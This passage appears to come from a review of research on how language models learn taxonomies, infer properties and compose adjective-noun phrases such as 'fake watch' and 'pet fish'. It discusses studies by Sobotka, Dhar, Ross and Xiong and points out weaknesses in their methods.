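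Sobotka and colleagues also gave one member of a pair an extra property and left it out of every sentence about its partner. For the partner, the models still assigned this property a higher probability than properties that belonged to things outside the pair. This difference disappeared when the training text omitted the shared properties. Consistent with the models' behaviour, a clustering program recovered the whole tree from the vectors of a one-billion-parameter model after it was trained on the sentences, but not before.

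Models with more previous training generalised better, but larger models generalised less when the amount of data stayed the same. Larger models also memorised the separate facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that they therefore need the groups less. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to current commercial models, which are much larger and train on far more data.

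The experiment shows that a network can learn a taxonomy that is never stated explicitly. However, every member of a group in this taxonomy has all the group's properties, so the models never had to learn properties that most members have but a few lack, as when most birds fly but penguins don't.

Earlier work suggests that similarity affects models' inferences even where logic makes it irrelevant. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) gave models a premise about one category, using an invented property such as "is daxable", and asked whether another category had the property. In every model, the probability of a "yes" correlated with how similar the two categories were. If all birds are daxable, penguins are daxable as surely as robins are, so a strictly logical reasoner would ignore the difference between them. People do not always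 ignore it either, as their doubts about Lithuanian strawberries show. Kanishka Misra and colleagues had tested 22 still older models on knowledge of properties in *COMPS* (2022), and suspected that previous research had underestimated such models' knowledge.

### Fake watches and homemade cats

Phrases made of an adjective and a noun provide a simple test of whether language models understand new combinations, the ability at the centre of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to neural networks. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, used three tasks:

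| Task | A valid inference | An invalid inference |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the adjective | A runner who set a new record set a record | An alleged thief is a thief |
| Move to a broader noun | A red car is a red vehicle | A small elephant is a small animal |
| Recognise a misleading compound | A trenchcoat is a coat | A turncoat is a coat |

The elephant requires the kind of adjustment that Kamp and Partee proposed for striped apples, because "small" means small for an elephant.

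Scores varied greatly across the 12 models. On the task of dropping the adjective, one version of LLaMA-2 scored 78 and a version trained to follow instructions scored 18. Dhar and colleagues conclude that larger size and training on instructions do not reliably improve composition. However, three models scored exactly 78.49 on this task, and five scored exactly 33.33 on the task with broader nouns. A model that always gives the same answer would score 33.33 if the two answers were equally common. Some of the models were therefore probably not making the inference, and a fall from 78 does not necessarily mean that a model has become worse at composition.

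Dhar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the right answer from the models' internal vectors. The classifier did better than chance for every model, even where the model's own answers were poor. This shows that the vectors contain relevant information, but not that the models use it. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so their wrong answers are weak evidence of what current models can do.

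Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, studied harder adjectives, such as "fake". A fake watch is usually still a watch, but a fake dollar bill is not a dollar bill. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which properties a thing needs to be a watch and which are only typical of watches. Ross and colleagues compared how models and people rated 798 phrases, on a five-point scale, for whether the thing described is still an instance of the noun. Of these phrases, 180 never occurred in a large sample of web text.

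For 28 of the phrases, Ross and colleagues also wrote short stories that settled the answer. For example, a fake crowd may be a crowd if it consists of paid actors, but not if it consists of painted dummies. With a story, the best models did about as well as people. Nearly all the models did as well on new phrases as on common ones, with and without stories, so they cannot simply have memorised the answers. The study leaves open whether the models compose meanings as linguists think people do or rely on some shortcut.

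Without a story, people disagree, and the models did not reproduce the pattern of disagreement. Even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, matched the spread of human ratings for at most 75% of the phrases. The models had trouble with unusual cases such as "homemade cat", which some people deny is a cat. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible, Llama 3 70B scored 0.08 for ordinary adjectives and 0.26 for adjectives like "fake". The latter score is worse than the 0.20 that would result from giving all five ratings the same probability.

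### Both a horse and a zebra

These tests concern whether an inference is valid or a thing belongs to a category, not how typical the thing is of that category. Xiong's study comes closer to typicality, because it computes a profile of properties for a combination from the profiles of its parts. For each property, the profile for "A and B" takes the lower of the values for A and B. This is Zadeh's minimum rule again, applied to properties instead of degrees of membership.

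The minimum rule gives the wrong profile for many phrases. A bird of prey should fly like other birds and hunt like other predators. But if birds score low on hunting and predators score low on flying, the rule makes the bird of prey score low on both. It also gives a pet fish a low score for living in a house, because fish in general score low on that. Xiong's own definition requires a combination to have the properties of both concepts, which would mean taking the higher score.

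The method still ranked the right WordNet term higher than simple averaging did, probably because it finds things that resemble both concepts. For "eagle" and "falcon" it returned hawks and ospreys, and for "horse" and "zebra" it returned ponies and stallions. These are similar animals rather than the intersection of the two concepts, which for "horse" and "zebra" contains no ordinary animal.

None of these experiments measured the conjunction effect, or whether models, like people, rate "baby ducks have webbed feet" as less likely to be true than "ducks have webbed feet". Measuring the conjunction effect would only require having a model rate the same item as a pet, as a fish and as a pet fish, in separate conversations. The phrases would have to be new, as many of Ross and colleagues' were, because a model trained on the literature on guppies could repeat the human answer without combining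 the concepts.
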